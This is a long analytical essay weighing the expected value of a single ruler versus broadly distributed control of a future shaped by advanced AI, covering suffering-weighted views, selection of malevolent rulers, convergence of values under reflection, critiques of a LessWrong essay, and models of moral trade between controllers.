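Suppose the best future a ruler might create scores 1 and the worst scores −k. If k is 1, the worst future is as bad as the best is good, and if k is greater than 1, it is worse than that. On some moral views, value has an upper limit but no lower one, so k could be enormous. The previous section mentioned one such view, on which k is 10,000.

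Without such a limit, k depends partly on whether a given amount of resources can produce more pain than pleasure. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers this question for people who care only about total pleasure minus pain. He compares computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy ("hedonium") with computers designed to produce as much pain as possible ("dolorium"). He expects both to be equally efficient by symmetry, because pleasure and pain seem to make similar demands on a mind, such as links to memory and decision-making.

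In human experience, the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman's evolutionary explanation is that a deadly injury reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single sexual encounter increases it, so natural selection made the pain of injury stronger than the pleasure of sex. Designers of artificial minds wouldn't have to copy this imbalance. If he is right, a society would need to spend only moderately more on pleasure than on pain for its future to be good overall, and even quite weak benevolence might be enough.

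A commenter, Gwern, objected that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that it is easy to cause pain by stimulating nerves but hard to cause pleasure. Shulman replied that evolution tied pain to injury because the connection was useful, and that nobody needs to build it into a machine.

Knutsson (2017) thinks the question is too vague to answer. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, which nobody could settle without knowing what counts as one unit of each. Even if the pleasure and pain machines were equally efficient, the pain machine might be cheaper or easier to design. Shulman's claim is also about total amounts, which can consist of many mild feelings, so the worst pain could still be much more intense than the best pleasure. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* cites a view, going back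 to Epicurus, that pleasure reaches its limit when pain is completely absent. On that view, no pleasure could be the counterpart of the worst agony.

Knutsson's doubts make it hard to be confident that k is 1, but they don't show that it is large. There is also reason to expect most bad rulers to fall well short of the worst possible future on a linear view. A ruler who made a hell for a billion people he hated and kept it running around a single star would commit a monstrous crime, but he would use only one part in 10²² of the reachable stars. To get k near 1, he would have to want more and more suffering without limit, and use whole galaxies to produce it. Some people are vindictive and a few enjoy cruelty, but very few are likely to want that.

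Suffering produced as a by-product could grow much further, because it would spread with the ruler's economy. But it would probably be less intense, since nobody would design it to hurt. Shulman expects computers optimised for other tasks to matter orders of magnitude less than hedonium or dolorium.

A ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would also have few practical reasons to be cruel. Leopold II's agents terrorised the people of the Congo because he wanted their rubber, and many dictators have tortured people to stay in power. Davidson suggests that even someone with a very bad character might behave better once he had secured his power, because hurting people would no longer gain him much. But this applies only to cruelty that serves some other purpose. A ruler who hurt people out of revenge or sadism would have no material reason to stop.

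### Whether bad people are more likely to win

So far, this section has treated rulers as if they came from the general population. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* suggests that someone who seized power for himself and a few others would probably be self-obsessed and have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). The Effective Altruism Forum article *What is malevolence?* makes the same prediction because malevolence correlates with gaining and keeping power. It adds that people in control of transformative AI would pose a nontrivial risk even if they were no more malevolent than average.

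A modest difference in rulers' average moral character could greatly change the odds of the best and worst futures. Dark traits lie on a continuum, so suppose that moral character follows a bell curve, and that the best 10% of people would create a perfect future and the worst 1% a horrific one. A ruler drawn at random gives an expected value of 9%, as in the coin example. If rulers are on average half a standard deviation worse than the general population, the chance of a perfect future falls to 3.7%, the chance of a horrific one rises to 3.4%, and the expected value is close to zero. If they are a full standard deviation worse, the chances are 1.1% and 9.2%, and the expected value is about −8%.

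The one-dimensional curve probably exaggerates this, because excellent values require more than a lack of malevolence, and some ruthless people may have good ideas about the future. Davidson also thinks that whether someone seizes power depends less on their long-term goals than on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom, so a usurper could have fairly ordinary hopes for the world.

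An online commenter, replying to MacAskill, doubts that someone who took over the world using AI would be worse than average. Past dictators needed a talent for political manoeuvring and a will to dominate people, but taking over with AI might depend more on technical foresight and an appreciation of how much is at stake. The commenter also thinks the average person's values are poor, which makes them easier for a dictator to match.

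This is possible, but it applies best if the person who builds the AI ends up in charge. *Alignment to Evil* argues that an existing authoritarian who understood what was happening would use the army and the police to take control of the project. The ruler would then have risen in the traditional way, and the AI would only have made him more powerful. Even a technical founder would have to be willing to overrule everybody else, which many decent people would refuse to do.

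If a large group rose to power by the same route as a single ruler, selection lowers the expected value of its rule just as much. Broad control has the advantage because it includes people who never sought power.

### An illustrative break-even calculation

Whether one-person rule is worth the gamble depends on the probability of a horrific future, p, and how bad that future would be, k. As an illustration, suppose broad control reliably achieves 0.07 of attainable value, while one-person rule achieves 0.5 with probability 1 − p and −k with probability p. The expected value of one-person rule is then 0.5 × (1 − p) − pk, which equals that of broad control when k = (0.5 × (1 − p) − 0.07)/p.

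The 0.07 is within MacAskill's estimate of 5% to 10% for the future if humanity survives, although his estimate covers futures under all kinds of government, not only broad control. A defender of concentrated control guessed the range of 1% to 10% for p. The 0.5 is a generous assumption, so the last column of the table uses 0.1 instead, roughly the average for a random ruler in the coin example when he does no harm.

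| Chance of a horrific future | k at which the options tie, if the ruler otherwise achieves 0.5 | k at which they tie, if he otherwise achieves 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.5 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 0.2 |

In the middle column, one-person rule looks like a good bet unless the horrific future is much worse than the best future is good. Even at a 10% risk, the horrific future would have to be nearly four times as bad as the best future is good before broad control became the better choice. If it were only equally bad, the risk would have to reach about 29%.

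If rulers otherwise achieve only 0.1, a 5% risk of a future half as bad as the best future is good cancels the advantage. The bet therefore depends at least as much on what a typical ruler does as on what the worst ones do. The defender of concentrated control expects a 90% to 99% chance of good to very good outcomes, but he counts a future as good if the people living in it and most thoughtful people today would approve of it. If near-best futures are a narrow target, such a future could easily score far below 0.5, or even below 0.07.

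To average 0.5, a ruler would need to have nearly the right values about half the time, or to use about half of all resources well. Most people who think that average is likely also believe that secure rulers become better over time. Someone who rejects that belief should use a column closer to the last one.

Someone who thinks there is no lower limit to value has much less room for error. With k at 10,000, the options tie when the chance of a monstrous ruler is about one in 23,000, even if the ruler otherwise achieves a value of 0.5. Nobody can estimate that chance so precisely, and the person's choice would therefore depend almost entirely on how much they trusted that view of value.

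The calculation also assumes that the chooser maximises expected value. *Risk-averse decision theories and the choice of controller* explains why a cautious person might refuse the bet at much smaller values of k.

### Views that give suffering extra weight

Some people think that suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. In a simple version of this view, called weak negative utilitarianism, suffering counts w times as much. Suppose the horrific future contains as much suffering as the best future contains happiness, and that the other futures contain none. Then k equals w, and the middle column of the last table shows how much weight on suffering it takes to reject one-person rule. Someone who gives suffering a weight of ten would reject it at a 5% or 10% risk but accept it at 1%.

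A society of billions of independent controllers would probably contain some suffering too. Suppose broad control produces 0.08 of attainable value in happiness and 0.01 in suffering, so it still scores 0.07 when both count equally. The table compares the two cases, assuming the ruler achieves 0.5 when he isn't horrific.

| Chance of a horrific future | Weight on suffering above which broad control is better, if it contains no suffering | The same, if 0.01 of it is suffering |
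|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.5 | none |
| 5% | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 4.1 |

At a 1% risk in the last column, no weight is high enough to favour broad control. One-person rule has a 1% chance of producing a full measure of suffering, and broad control is certain to produce a hundredth of it, so the expected amounts are the same. Increasing the weight lowers both scores equally, and the ruler stays ahead because he achieves more happiness. (He would lose some of this lead if his ordinary futures also contained suffering, as they would if he ran his economy on digital servants with bad lives.)

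The coin example gives the same result. With a weight of ten, one ruler and a very large group both have an expected value of 10% − 10 × 1%, which is zero. As long as harm grows in proportion to resources, someone who cares mostly about suffering therefore has no reason to oppose concentration just because its outcomes are more spread out. People who think no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering can ignore happiness and ask which regime would have less extreme suffering in expectation.

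One reason to expect less suffering under broad control is that people who win sole power may be crueller than average. If 9% of them would create horrors, compared with 1% of the general population, one-person rule has nine times the expected suffering. Broad control also lets people stop one another. If 99% of controllers wouldn't create horrors themselves, most of them might vote to forbid the rest from doing so, whereas nobody could forbid a sole ruler anything. Much less than 1% of resources would then go to cruelty, provided that the ban covered distant galaxies as well as nearby ones and that its supporters recognised that the victims could suffer. The ban would also have to stop groups from creating suffering to extort concessions from people who care about it, a danger that a ruler without rivals doesn't face (discussed in *Threats and destructive actors when many hold power*).

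## Whether controllers' values improve or diverge once they hold power

The break-even calculation treats a ruler's values as fixed from the day he takes power. But a ruler who kept control for thousands of years, with an AI adviser more capable than any human, could change his mind about almost everything, so the bet depends on the values he ends with. If nearly everyone who thought for long enough came to want the best future, it would hardly matter who won power, as long as the winner did that thinking before making any permanent choices (see *Irreversibility and the correction of errors*).

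### What convergence would do to the odds

Forethought asks whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They might instead agree on a false view, or discover the true one and not care about it, or only a few of them might both discover it and care.

The motivation also has to be a desire for the good *de dicto*, as philosophers call wanting what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who helps the poor, and would carry on in the same way after learning that something else was better, wants a particular thing that happens to be good. Only someone who wants the good *de dicto* would follow an argument to a surprising conclusion about how to use a galaxy.

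In the basic model of random controllers, reflection changes p, the share of people with good values.

| Share with good values after reflection | Expected score | Standard deviation, one ruler (points) | Standard deviation, 100 independent controllers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 1% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 5 |
| 99% | 99% | 10 | 1 |

If reflection moved people's values away from a narrow target in many directions, the futures they chose would be more varied, but most would be worth close to nothing. The range of value would widen if reflection also led more people to want something horrific. One-person rule has the highest variance when reflection leads about half of all people to good values. When it does so for nearly everyone, the variance falls again, and even a ruler chosen at random does very well.

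Nobody knows which row applies, and the answer affects all controllers at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that reflection leads 90% of people to the right values, and a 90% chance that it leads only 1% of them there. A single random ruler then has an expected score of 9.9%, with a standard deviation of about 30 points. Dividing power among a billion controllers who reflect separately leaves the expected score unchanged and lowers the standard deviation only to about 27 points, so it barely reduces the risk, as in the earlier example of uncertainty about p.

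### Reasons to expect agreement

Moral opinion on slavery, civil rights and the status of women has moved in one broad direction over the last few centuries. The World Values Survey, an international series of opinion polls, finds that people become more secular and value self-expression more as their societies grow richer. Most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies, which would have looked bizarre two hundred years ago.

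Forethought thinks this is only weak evidence that people will converge on the truth. People with modern values will naturally think that history has moved towards better ones. The trend may also have causes that won't last. It could be a single wave that would have gone differently if China had industrialised first, or a side effect of economies that need educated workers, which would end if human labour lost its value. Another possible cause is pressure to conform, which nobody could put on a ruler of everything. In 1890, after the US government had pressed the Mormon Church to end polygamy, the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

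Much past progress also came from mistreated groups who protested and organised. Animals can't do that, and neither can people who will exist only if somebody decides to create them.

Better advice is a stronger reason for optimism. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and a very capable AI system could settle the factual question. It could also point out mistakes in reasoning that people would recognise once they saw them. Because thinking would take so few resources, each person could run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years from different starting points. Forethought expects AI to become better at ethics than any human, but doubts that this would lead people to agree if they start from different intuitions and choose different ways of reflecting.

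A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that if people want whatever is best but are unsure what that is, pooling their information should bring their beliefs closer together. But the theorems behind this argument assume that people would interpret the same evidence in the same way. The argument also doesn't apply to people whose goals are fixed, since someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows can share every fact they know and still disagree.

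### Two walkers

People have done very little moral reflection so far, and that may be the only reason they agree as much as they do. Similarly, two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be near each other, whichever way they go. As Forethought points out, this tells us little about where they will be after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

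Forethought also pictures reflection as a partly random walk, in which new steps can go in any direction. On this picture, more reflection drives people further apart. If the steps are independent and equally long, a walker's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the start after n steps is √n steps. The gap between two walkers who start from the same point is the result of 2n independent steps, so its typical size is √(2n), about 1.4 times as large. After 10,000 steps, each is typically 100 steps from the start and 141 from the other.

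The result is very different if something pulls the walkers towards one place. Suppose that at every turn a walker covers a tenth of the remaining distance to that place, then takes a random step. However far away the walkers begin, they end up about 2.3 steps from it and 3.2 steps from each other. Long reflection would then help a great deal, even if most of anyone's thoughts were noise.

The random walk is only an analogy, and it may be too pessimistic, since people don't choose arguments at random. But technology will probably make people's values drift further. Some people may stay human, while others enhance their bodies or copy their minds into computers and redesign them. People may also take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities.

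### What could pull people together

The best candidate for a pull is moral truth. Forethought argues that convergence is unlikely whether or not there is any.

If moral realism is correct, there are moral facts to discover, so the beliefs of people who reflect well are more likely to converge. But facts that don't depend on what humans want might strike most people as weird or even alien. Philosophers also disagree about whether moral beliefs motivate people. If externalists are right, someone can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong and be no less inclined to steal, so a ruler could learn the moral truth and ignore it. If internalists are right, the belief itself brings some motivation, so a ruler who liked his life as it was would have a reason to avoid learning the truth, much as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity.

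If moral realism is false, the gap between morality and what people want is smaller, but there is less reason to expect different people's values to converge. On a simple subjectivist view, one outcome is better than another for you if you prefer it. On a more sophisticated view, it is better if you would prefer it after an ideal process of reflection. But if there is no objective morality, there is probably no objectively correct way to reflect either. People would differ on how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value simple theories, and how far they were willing to move from their starting views.

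To illustrate the problem, Forethought imagines two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible. They would still have to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. Shared human nature doesn't seem specific enough to settle all this. Forethought therefore doubts the common idea that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. Anything strong enough to bring all humans to the same narrow target would probably work on other minds too.

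Rulers' values might converge if, as one theory holds, goodness is a quality of experiences that we perceive directly. Anyone who had the best experiences would then be inclined to believe that they were good, and even selfish people might end up seeking the same things. But the best experiences may be so alien that nobody could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat couldn't know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. A selfish ruler would then have no reason to seek them.

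The second half of the dilemma, where there is no moral truth, depends heavily on the target being narrow. Two people who agreed on most things might be content with each other's futures if their considered views were easygoing. MacAskill expects that, without convergence, his own preferences after reflection would be closer to today's common sense. If he is right, people would also lose less by failing to converge. This weakens the case for pessimism, but also the case for the bet, because a moderately good future would satisfy him more easily.

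### Whether people would follow their own conclusions

Someone who knew what a wiser version of themselves would want might still not want to do it. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for your partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, you might conclude that your partner's interests deserve no special weight and that the money should go elsewhere, but few people would skip the present for that reason.

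An adviser could take someone in power through the argument, but an argument that would convince them after a million years of thought may not convince them in an afternoon. Forethought compares this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. People in power may also limit in advance what they reflect on. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out, not whether it is wrong. A ruler could ask his AI system for the best future consistent with his religion without questioning the religion itself.

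Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea confusing, expect their views to survive reflection, or see their reflective selves as undesirably alien. But people today have never had such an adviser, and attitudes might change once many people had one.

Values can also shift in a population without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the distant future have a reason to save more, and perhaps to have more children, so their share of wealth and population could grow over time. This could help under broad control, but not under one-person rule, where there is no group of people with different values to select from. It might also be too slow if the most important decisions come early, and it favours all patient people, including selfish and fanatical ones.

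### The case that secure power improves people

The fullest defence of the opposite view is *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), an essay by Seth Herd on the forum LessWrong. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Herd accepts that competition for power makes people worse and that the winners start out somewhat worse than average. But he thinks secure power would improve most of them by more than the competition had harmed them.

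His argument starts from the claim that nearly everyone wishes others more good than ill. He argues that people's behaviour, and eventually their character, depends largely on the situation they think they are in. Rulers have always been in a bad situation, since most monarchs risked death or torture for themselves and their families if they lost power, and their advisers had strong reasons to flatter them. A ruler with an obedient superintelligent AI and no rivals would have nothing to fear, could get honest answers to any question, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself.

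Herd supports this by arguing that most of the suffering under past rulers came from greed, fear and ignorance. He estimates that famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did. He also cites a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed. Russian nobles, on his account, exploited their serfs mostly for money, and some of the worst abuses happened when a noble faced financial ruin. Herd says he knows about serfdom only from asking AI models, so that example is weak evidence. And if secure power is so new that past tyrants don't count against his view, past rulers provide little support for it either.

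Herd doubts that a ruler would bind himself to his first plans, since that would mean giving up his own freedom. Herd argues that over decades or centuries the ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and would probably ask his AI whether they had a point. He could order it to flatter him, but he would do so knowingly and remember it, whereas people who deceive themselves usually don't notice. Herd thinks most people would end up with a roughly libertarian utilitarianism, which would give everyone else freedom and well-being while reserving a lot of resources for the ruler's own projects.

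Herd's estimate of a 90% to 99% chance of good or very good outcomes rests on this expectation. On a linear view of value, a ruler who kept a large share of resources for himself would still lose much of the attainable value, and Herd concedes that such a future might be a moral tragedy compared with the best one. He doesn't recommend this route as safe, but prefers it to letting many people control AI systems that could build new weapons. He would rather nobody built such systems until people understood them better.

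### Replies to the optimists

A commenter on the essay called its evidence "wishful thinking", arguing that a good person doesn't hurt others even when tempted, so evidence that tyrants hurt people for money or pleasure only shows that they were bad. Herd replied that profit would no longer matter to a ruler whose AI could produce anything, and that slightly more empathy than sadism would be enough for a good future on average. The argument about profit, like Davidson's similar point about secure rulers, doesn't cover cruelty for pleasure.

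Herd wrote the essay after a long debate with another LessWrong user, cousin_it, who expects people with less power to be treated worse. Leopold II was good to the Belgians while his agents brutalised the Congolese. Leopold wanted Congolese labour, so a closer comparison might be the early United States, which had little need of Native Americans and treated them terribly. Even a ruler with land and resources to spare might not share them with existing humans, because he could create creatures he liked better.

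Cousin_it also doubts that the ruler would have an honest adviser, because rulers have always wanted yes-men and would want AI systems that don't second-guess them. Such a system could flatter the ruler into thinking ever more of himself and seeing other people as less real. Herd concedes that leaders tend to collect flatterers, stick to bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that some would tell their AI to be sycophantic.

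Another reader argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve themselves because something in their lives is going wrong and they have run out of distractions, but a ruler with a superintelligent AI would always have more. The reader imagined a three-year-old whose AI grants every wish and whose mind matures only if the child asks. The child might never become a good adult, or even an average one.

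Time helps only if the ruler doesn't first do something that rules out improvement. Suppose that each year he has a 1% chance of seriously asking his AI to help him become a better person, and a 0.1% chance of altering his own mind in a way that stops him from ever asking. He then has a 91% chance of eventually asking, or 9% if the two chances are reversed. With unlimited time, only the ratio between the chances matters, so having centuries to think doesn't make improvement likely. Herd's optimism requires wise requests to be much more likely than irreversible foolish ones, and there is no evidence about either.

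### Yes-men and equals

A ruler can ignore a critic who depends on him more easily than one who is his equal. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes someone who seizes power alone and is left with people who rely on him completely and won't argue forcefully against his values. A small group with a single ideology could have the same problem, while several controllers who disagree can challenge one another.

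Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from moving from one controller to between ten and a hundred. This estimate rests on judgement rather than measurement, and it assumes that the controllers differ as much as randomly chosen people. The members of a junta would be much more alike, and like-minded groups tend to become more extreme through discussion, as the French students did. Adding a second faction may therefore help more than adding members to the first. Forethought's example is a coup by an AI company's staff and government officials together, rather than by either group alone. The benefit also depends on the controllers spending time with one another instead of retreating among flattering friends and AI systems.

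Having more controllers also helps because it raises the chance that one of them holds a rare moral view. Such a view may contain an insight that others would accept if somebody made the case for it, such as a kind of value that has nothing to do with consciousness. A controller who held the view could use AI to develop its strongest version and try to persuade the others. People without power could do this too, but they might lack the computing resources or fear offending the controllers they depended on.

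"Superreflectors" may be a substitute for such champions. Forethought uses the term for hypothetical controllers who would tell their AI systems to make the best case for every known human value system and invent millions of new ones. It guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this. One superreflector could find at least as much as all the champions together, so adding controllers helps only until the group probably includes a superreflector.

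| Controllers | Chance of at least one superreflector, if 1 person in 10 is one | If 1 in 100 is one | If 1 in 10,000 is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 63% |

For this reason, Forethought expects the benefit to continue up to about 10,000 controllers. The others would still have to listen to what the superreflector found. If they didn't, the few who held the right values might have to rely on trade with everyone else, which *Trade between controllers with different values* covers.

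Arguing can also make broad control more of a gamble, because people who persuade one another become more alike. If discussion made a hundred controllers as alike as the close associates described earlier, their average would vary as much as that of about five independent controllers. The added risk would be well worth taking if the better arguments usually won, since the average share of good controllers would rise. But Forethought worries that some ideas may convert people who merely consider them, and may also discourage them from changing their minds again. A hundred controllers in constant conversation might all adopt the same such idea.

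## Trade between controllers with different values

Controllers can make deals even if they never change one another's minds. If deals alone could achieve most of the attainable value, step 4 of the argument would be wrong, because broad control would need only a few people with good values and many others willing to trade with them, rather than wide agreement about what is good.

### What moral trade is

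People usually trade because they have different needs and tastes, but they can also trade because they disagree about right and wrong. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as any trade that differences in moral views make possible. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries most about farm animals, while Paul eats meat and gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul still thinks animals don't matter morally, and Victoria wouldn't have given that much for the sake of the poor alone. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they care about much more.

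Opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The two donations would roughly cancel out, so they both give to Oxfam instead, which they both support. They don't have to agree about which campaign is more effective. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as good as the other side's, each sees the two donations together as worth $500 to their own side. Each then prefers sending the $2,000 to Oxfam as long as they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

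A trade only has to look good to the people who make it. Ord accepts that it could make the world worse according to other people, or according to the correct moral view if nobody involved holds it. He thinks the second problem is unlikely, because people's views probably cluster near the correct one. This is less reassuring if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Two groups whose views were both nearly correct could then make a deal that pleased them both but achieved very little of the possible value. Trade reliably promotes what the correct view values only if someone who holds that view has something to trade.

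### Why different views can share a universe

Forethought gives the analogy of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. He could end up with most of them while owning a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Someone with unusual moral goals could do equally well if those goals required things that few other people wanted.

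Groups with different values could both gain by dividing up galaxies, as in Forethought's settlement where the majority takes the Milky Way and a minority takes the rest. Suppose 99% of people hold common-sense moral views, on which a good Milky Way would achieve almost everything worth achieving. The other 1% are total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible anywhere. If everybody owned an equal share of every galaxy, the utilitarians would control 1% of the universe and achieve about 1% of what they think is possible. They could instead trade their share of the Milky Way for the majority's shares of all the other galaxies. The utilitarians would then achieve almost 100%, and the majority would get the whole of the one galaxy it cares about.

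Forethought calls two views resource-compatible if the same resources can satisfy both almost fully. This could happen if groups want different places, with some preferring planets like Earth and others the most beautiful regions of space. It could also happen if some want resources soon, to help people alive now, while others can wait. Groups might also accept different levels of risk, such as the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Investors often trade because they expect different things to happen, but this motive would probably weaken because very capable AI advisers would leave them less to disagree about.

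Two views can also be compatible when both can be satisfied in the same place. A hedonist who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom could create a society of beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls this a hybrid good. It resembles the blended policies discussed earlier, except that each side accepts it only if it prefers the result to what it could do with its own share, so trade avoids the worst blends.

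Some hybrids need only a small adjustment. Forethought expects that most people may care little about the welfare of digital minds, but that a minority who did care could pay the rest to treat them well. Suppose that decent treatment reduces what an owner gets from digital workers by 1%, and that the minority controls 2% of all resources. Compensating everyone else would take just under half of the minority's resources. Trade would let the minority ensure good conditions for all digital workers, rather than the 2% it could ensure them for on its own.

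### A model of rare altruists

In *The value of moral diversity*, Forethought works out how many controllers it takes to benefit from such trades, using a model it credits to MacAskill. In the model, rare altruists, called bodhisattvas, want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. Rivals are also rare and also want as much of the universe as they can get, but for purposes the altruists consider nearly worthless, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Everyone else is easy to satisfy and cares mostly about the Milky Way.

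In the model, society auctions off the resources of space. The majority bids up prices in the Milky Way and nearby galaxies, which leaves the distant ones cheap, and the altruists and rivals divide those in proportion to their numbers. The model assumes that the correct moral view is linear and that the altruists hold it. The future's score is therefore close to the altruists' share of the distant galaxies, or zero if there are no altruists.

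Suppose that a random controller is an altruist with probability p and a rival with probability q. Any one altruist or rival is then an altruist with probability p/(p + q), so this is also the altruists' expected share, however many people of the two kinds there are. The chance that N controllers include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ. The expected value of the future is the product of the two:

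p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ]

The table uses Forethought's example, in which one person in 10,000 is an altruist and one in 10,000 is a rival.

| Controllers | Expected value | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Chance that altruists get all the distant galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 28 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 11 | 0.005% |
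| 1,000,000 | 50% | 3.5 | practically nil |

Without trade, the expected value would be 0.01% in every row, because altruists would control one ten-thousandth of the resources on average. With trade, the expected value is 5,000 times as high for a million controllers as for one. In this model, concentrating control lowers the expected value, so step 5 of the argument fails.

At first, the mean and the spread rise together, because each new controller is another chance to include an altruist. By about 30,000 controllers, the group almost certainly includes at least one altruist or rival. Adding more people then leaves the mean at 50% and only narrows the range around it.

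In this model, even someone who cared only about the chance of a perfect future should reject one-person rule. That chance peaks at 25% with about 7,000 controllers, compared with one in 10,000 under a single ruler. In the earlier model without trade, going from one controller to three removed most of the chance of a perfect future. With trade, a choice like the original bet remains only between larger groups. Ten thousand controllers have a 23% chance of a perfect future and a 37% chance of a worthless one, which occurs when the group includes no altruist. A million controllers get close to half of attainable value almost every time, and their mean is slightly higher.

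The numbers of controllers depend on rates that nobody has measured. Forethought's estimate of p multiplies three guesses: the share of people committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good (0.1% to 50%), the share of those who would reflect in the right way (10% to 50%), and the share of that group who would have started from the right intuitions (1% to 100%). Forethought expects rivals to be roughly as rare as altruists, since both need an unusual interest in distant galaxies. If one group is no more than about a thousand times as common as the other, it expects adding controllers to keep helping up to somewhere between 100,000 and a million.

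The model also assumes that controllers are equally rich on average and differ as much as random people do. If a thousand controllers were colleagues in five cliques, and the members of each clique had identical values, the expected score would be 0.05% instead of 9%. Selection could also limit the score. If a route to power let rivals through as often as before but altruists only a tenth as often, the expected score could not exceed 9%, however many people came to power that way.

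### When many controllers want as much as possible

The altruists in the model do well because almost nobody competes with them for distant galaxies. Few people today care what happens there, and those who do tend to be altruistic. Competition could increase if people became rich enough to satisfy all their limited wants and had only unlimited ones left. Long reflection might also lead more people to linear views, on which value grows in proportion to resources.

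Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N is an altruist, altruists will make up about 10 in N of the people with roughly linear preferences. This implies that one person in ten has such preferences. If altruists are still one in 10,000, they would get about 0.1% of the distant galaxies instead of 50%, and adding controllers would stop helping after the first few dozen. MacAskill's estimate of 5% to 10% for the expected value of the future lies between these two results.

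Altruists and their rivals could still trade with each other, but they would have much less to gain. In *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought considers a hedonist and a lover of freedom who each own a galaxy. The hedonist could make the inhabitants of his galaxy freer with only a small loss of pleasure, and the lover of freedom could make hers happier with only a small loss of freedom. Without a deal, each achieves half of what they could with both galaxies, so a deal could at most double what each achieves, even if it made both galaxies almost perfect by both standards. A hundredfold gain from this kind of trade would require a hundred value systems and a hybrid good that was nearly the best possible by all of them, and Forethought doubts that such a good usually exists.

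A hybrid use of resources can be worth adopting even if it is far from the best by anyone's values. If a hundred controllers with different values each hold 1% of resources, they all gain from any hybrid that achieves more than 1% of the maximum value by each controller's standards. But the best use may be different for each controller and a thousand times better than the alternatives. A hybrid that was nobody's best use would then achieve only about 0.1% of the maximum for each of them, so they would all do ten times better by keeping their own shares.

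Similar views can be especially hard to combine. Forethought imagines Annie and Bob, who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment. Annie and Bob can probably gain less by trading with each other than either could by trading with Claudia, because no act of worship can honour both gods. People who had converged on nearly everything could therefore have little to trade.

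Linear preferences also make fighting more tempting. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how rivals could share goals, notes that when two sides divide a fixed total, one side's gain is the other's loss. But it adds that value often grows with the logarithm of resources, in which case going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

Suppose two groups have made their combined resources a thousand times larger by cooperating, and one of them considers seizing the other's half. If it wins, its resources double, and if it loses, it falls back to what it had before they cooperated. A group with logarithmic preferences would need a 91% chance of winning for the attempt to be worthwhile, because it would gain one doubling if it won and lose ten if it lost. A group with linear preferences would need only about 50%.

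If linear groups do gain from pooling resources, they can share the benefit through a lottery. Ord describes two people choosing how to spend a Sunday afternoon on good causes. They would achieve much more by working together, but each values the other's project so much less that joining it would be worse than working alone. They can toss a coin and both work on the winner's project. The same reasoning could lead rival groups to stake the whole future on one draw, but only if a single project achieved far more than separate ones, which is doubtful at that scale. Ord also finds that payments usually work better than lotteries. Both people could do better if they chose one project and its supporter redirected some of their own donations to a charity the other prefers.

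### What stops good deals

Even people who would all benefit from a trade may fail to make it. Ord finds strikingly little moral trade today, though politicians often do it, as when a senator with the deciding vote supports several government bills in return for one policy. Before the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites let thousands of voters in different states offer to swap votes, so that a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter elsewhere voted for Nader. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to take matching donations meant for the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of legal doubts. Ord thinks the gains from moral trade could be large, but doubts they could match those from ordinary trade.

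He mainly blames a lack of trust, which has two parts. The first is doubt that people will do what they promised, since Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. They could check up on each other, or each could put down a deposit that they would lose by cheating. Forethought expects very advanced AI to solve most of this problem with contracts that nobody could break, and to make deals very easy to find and negotiate.

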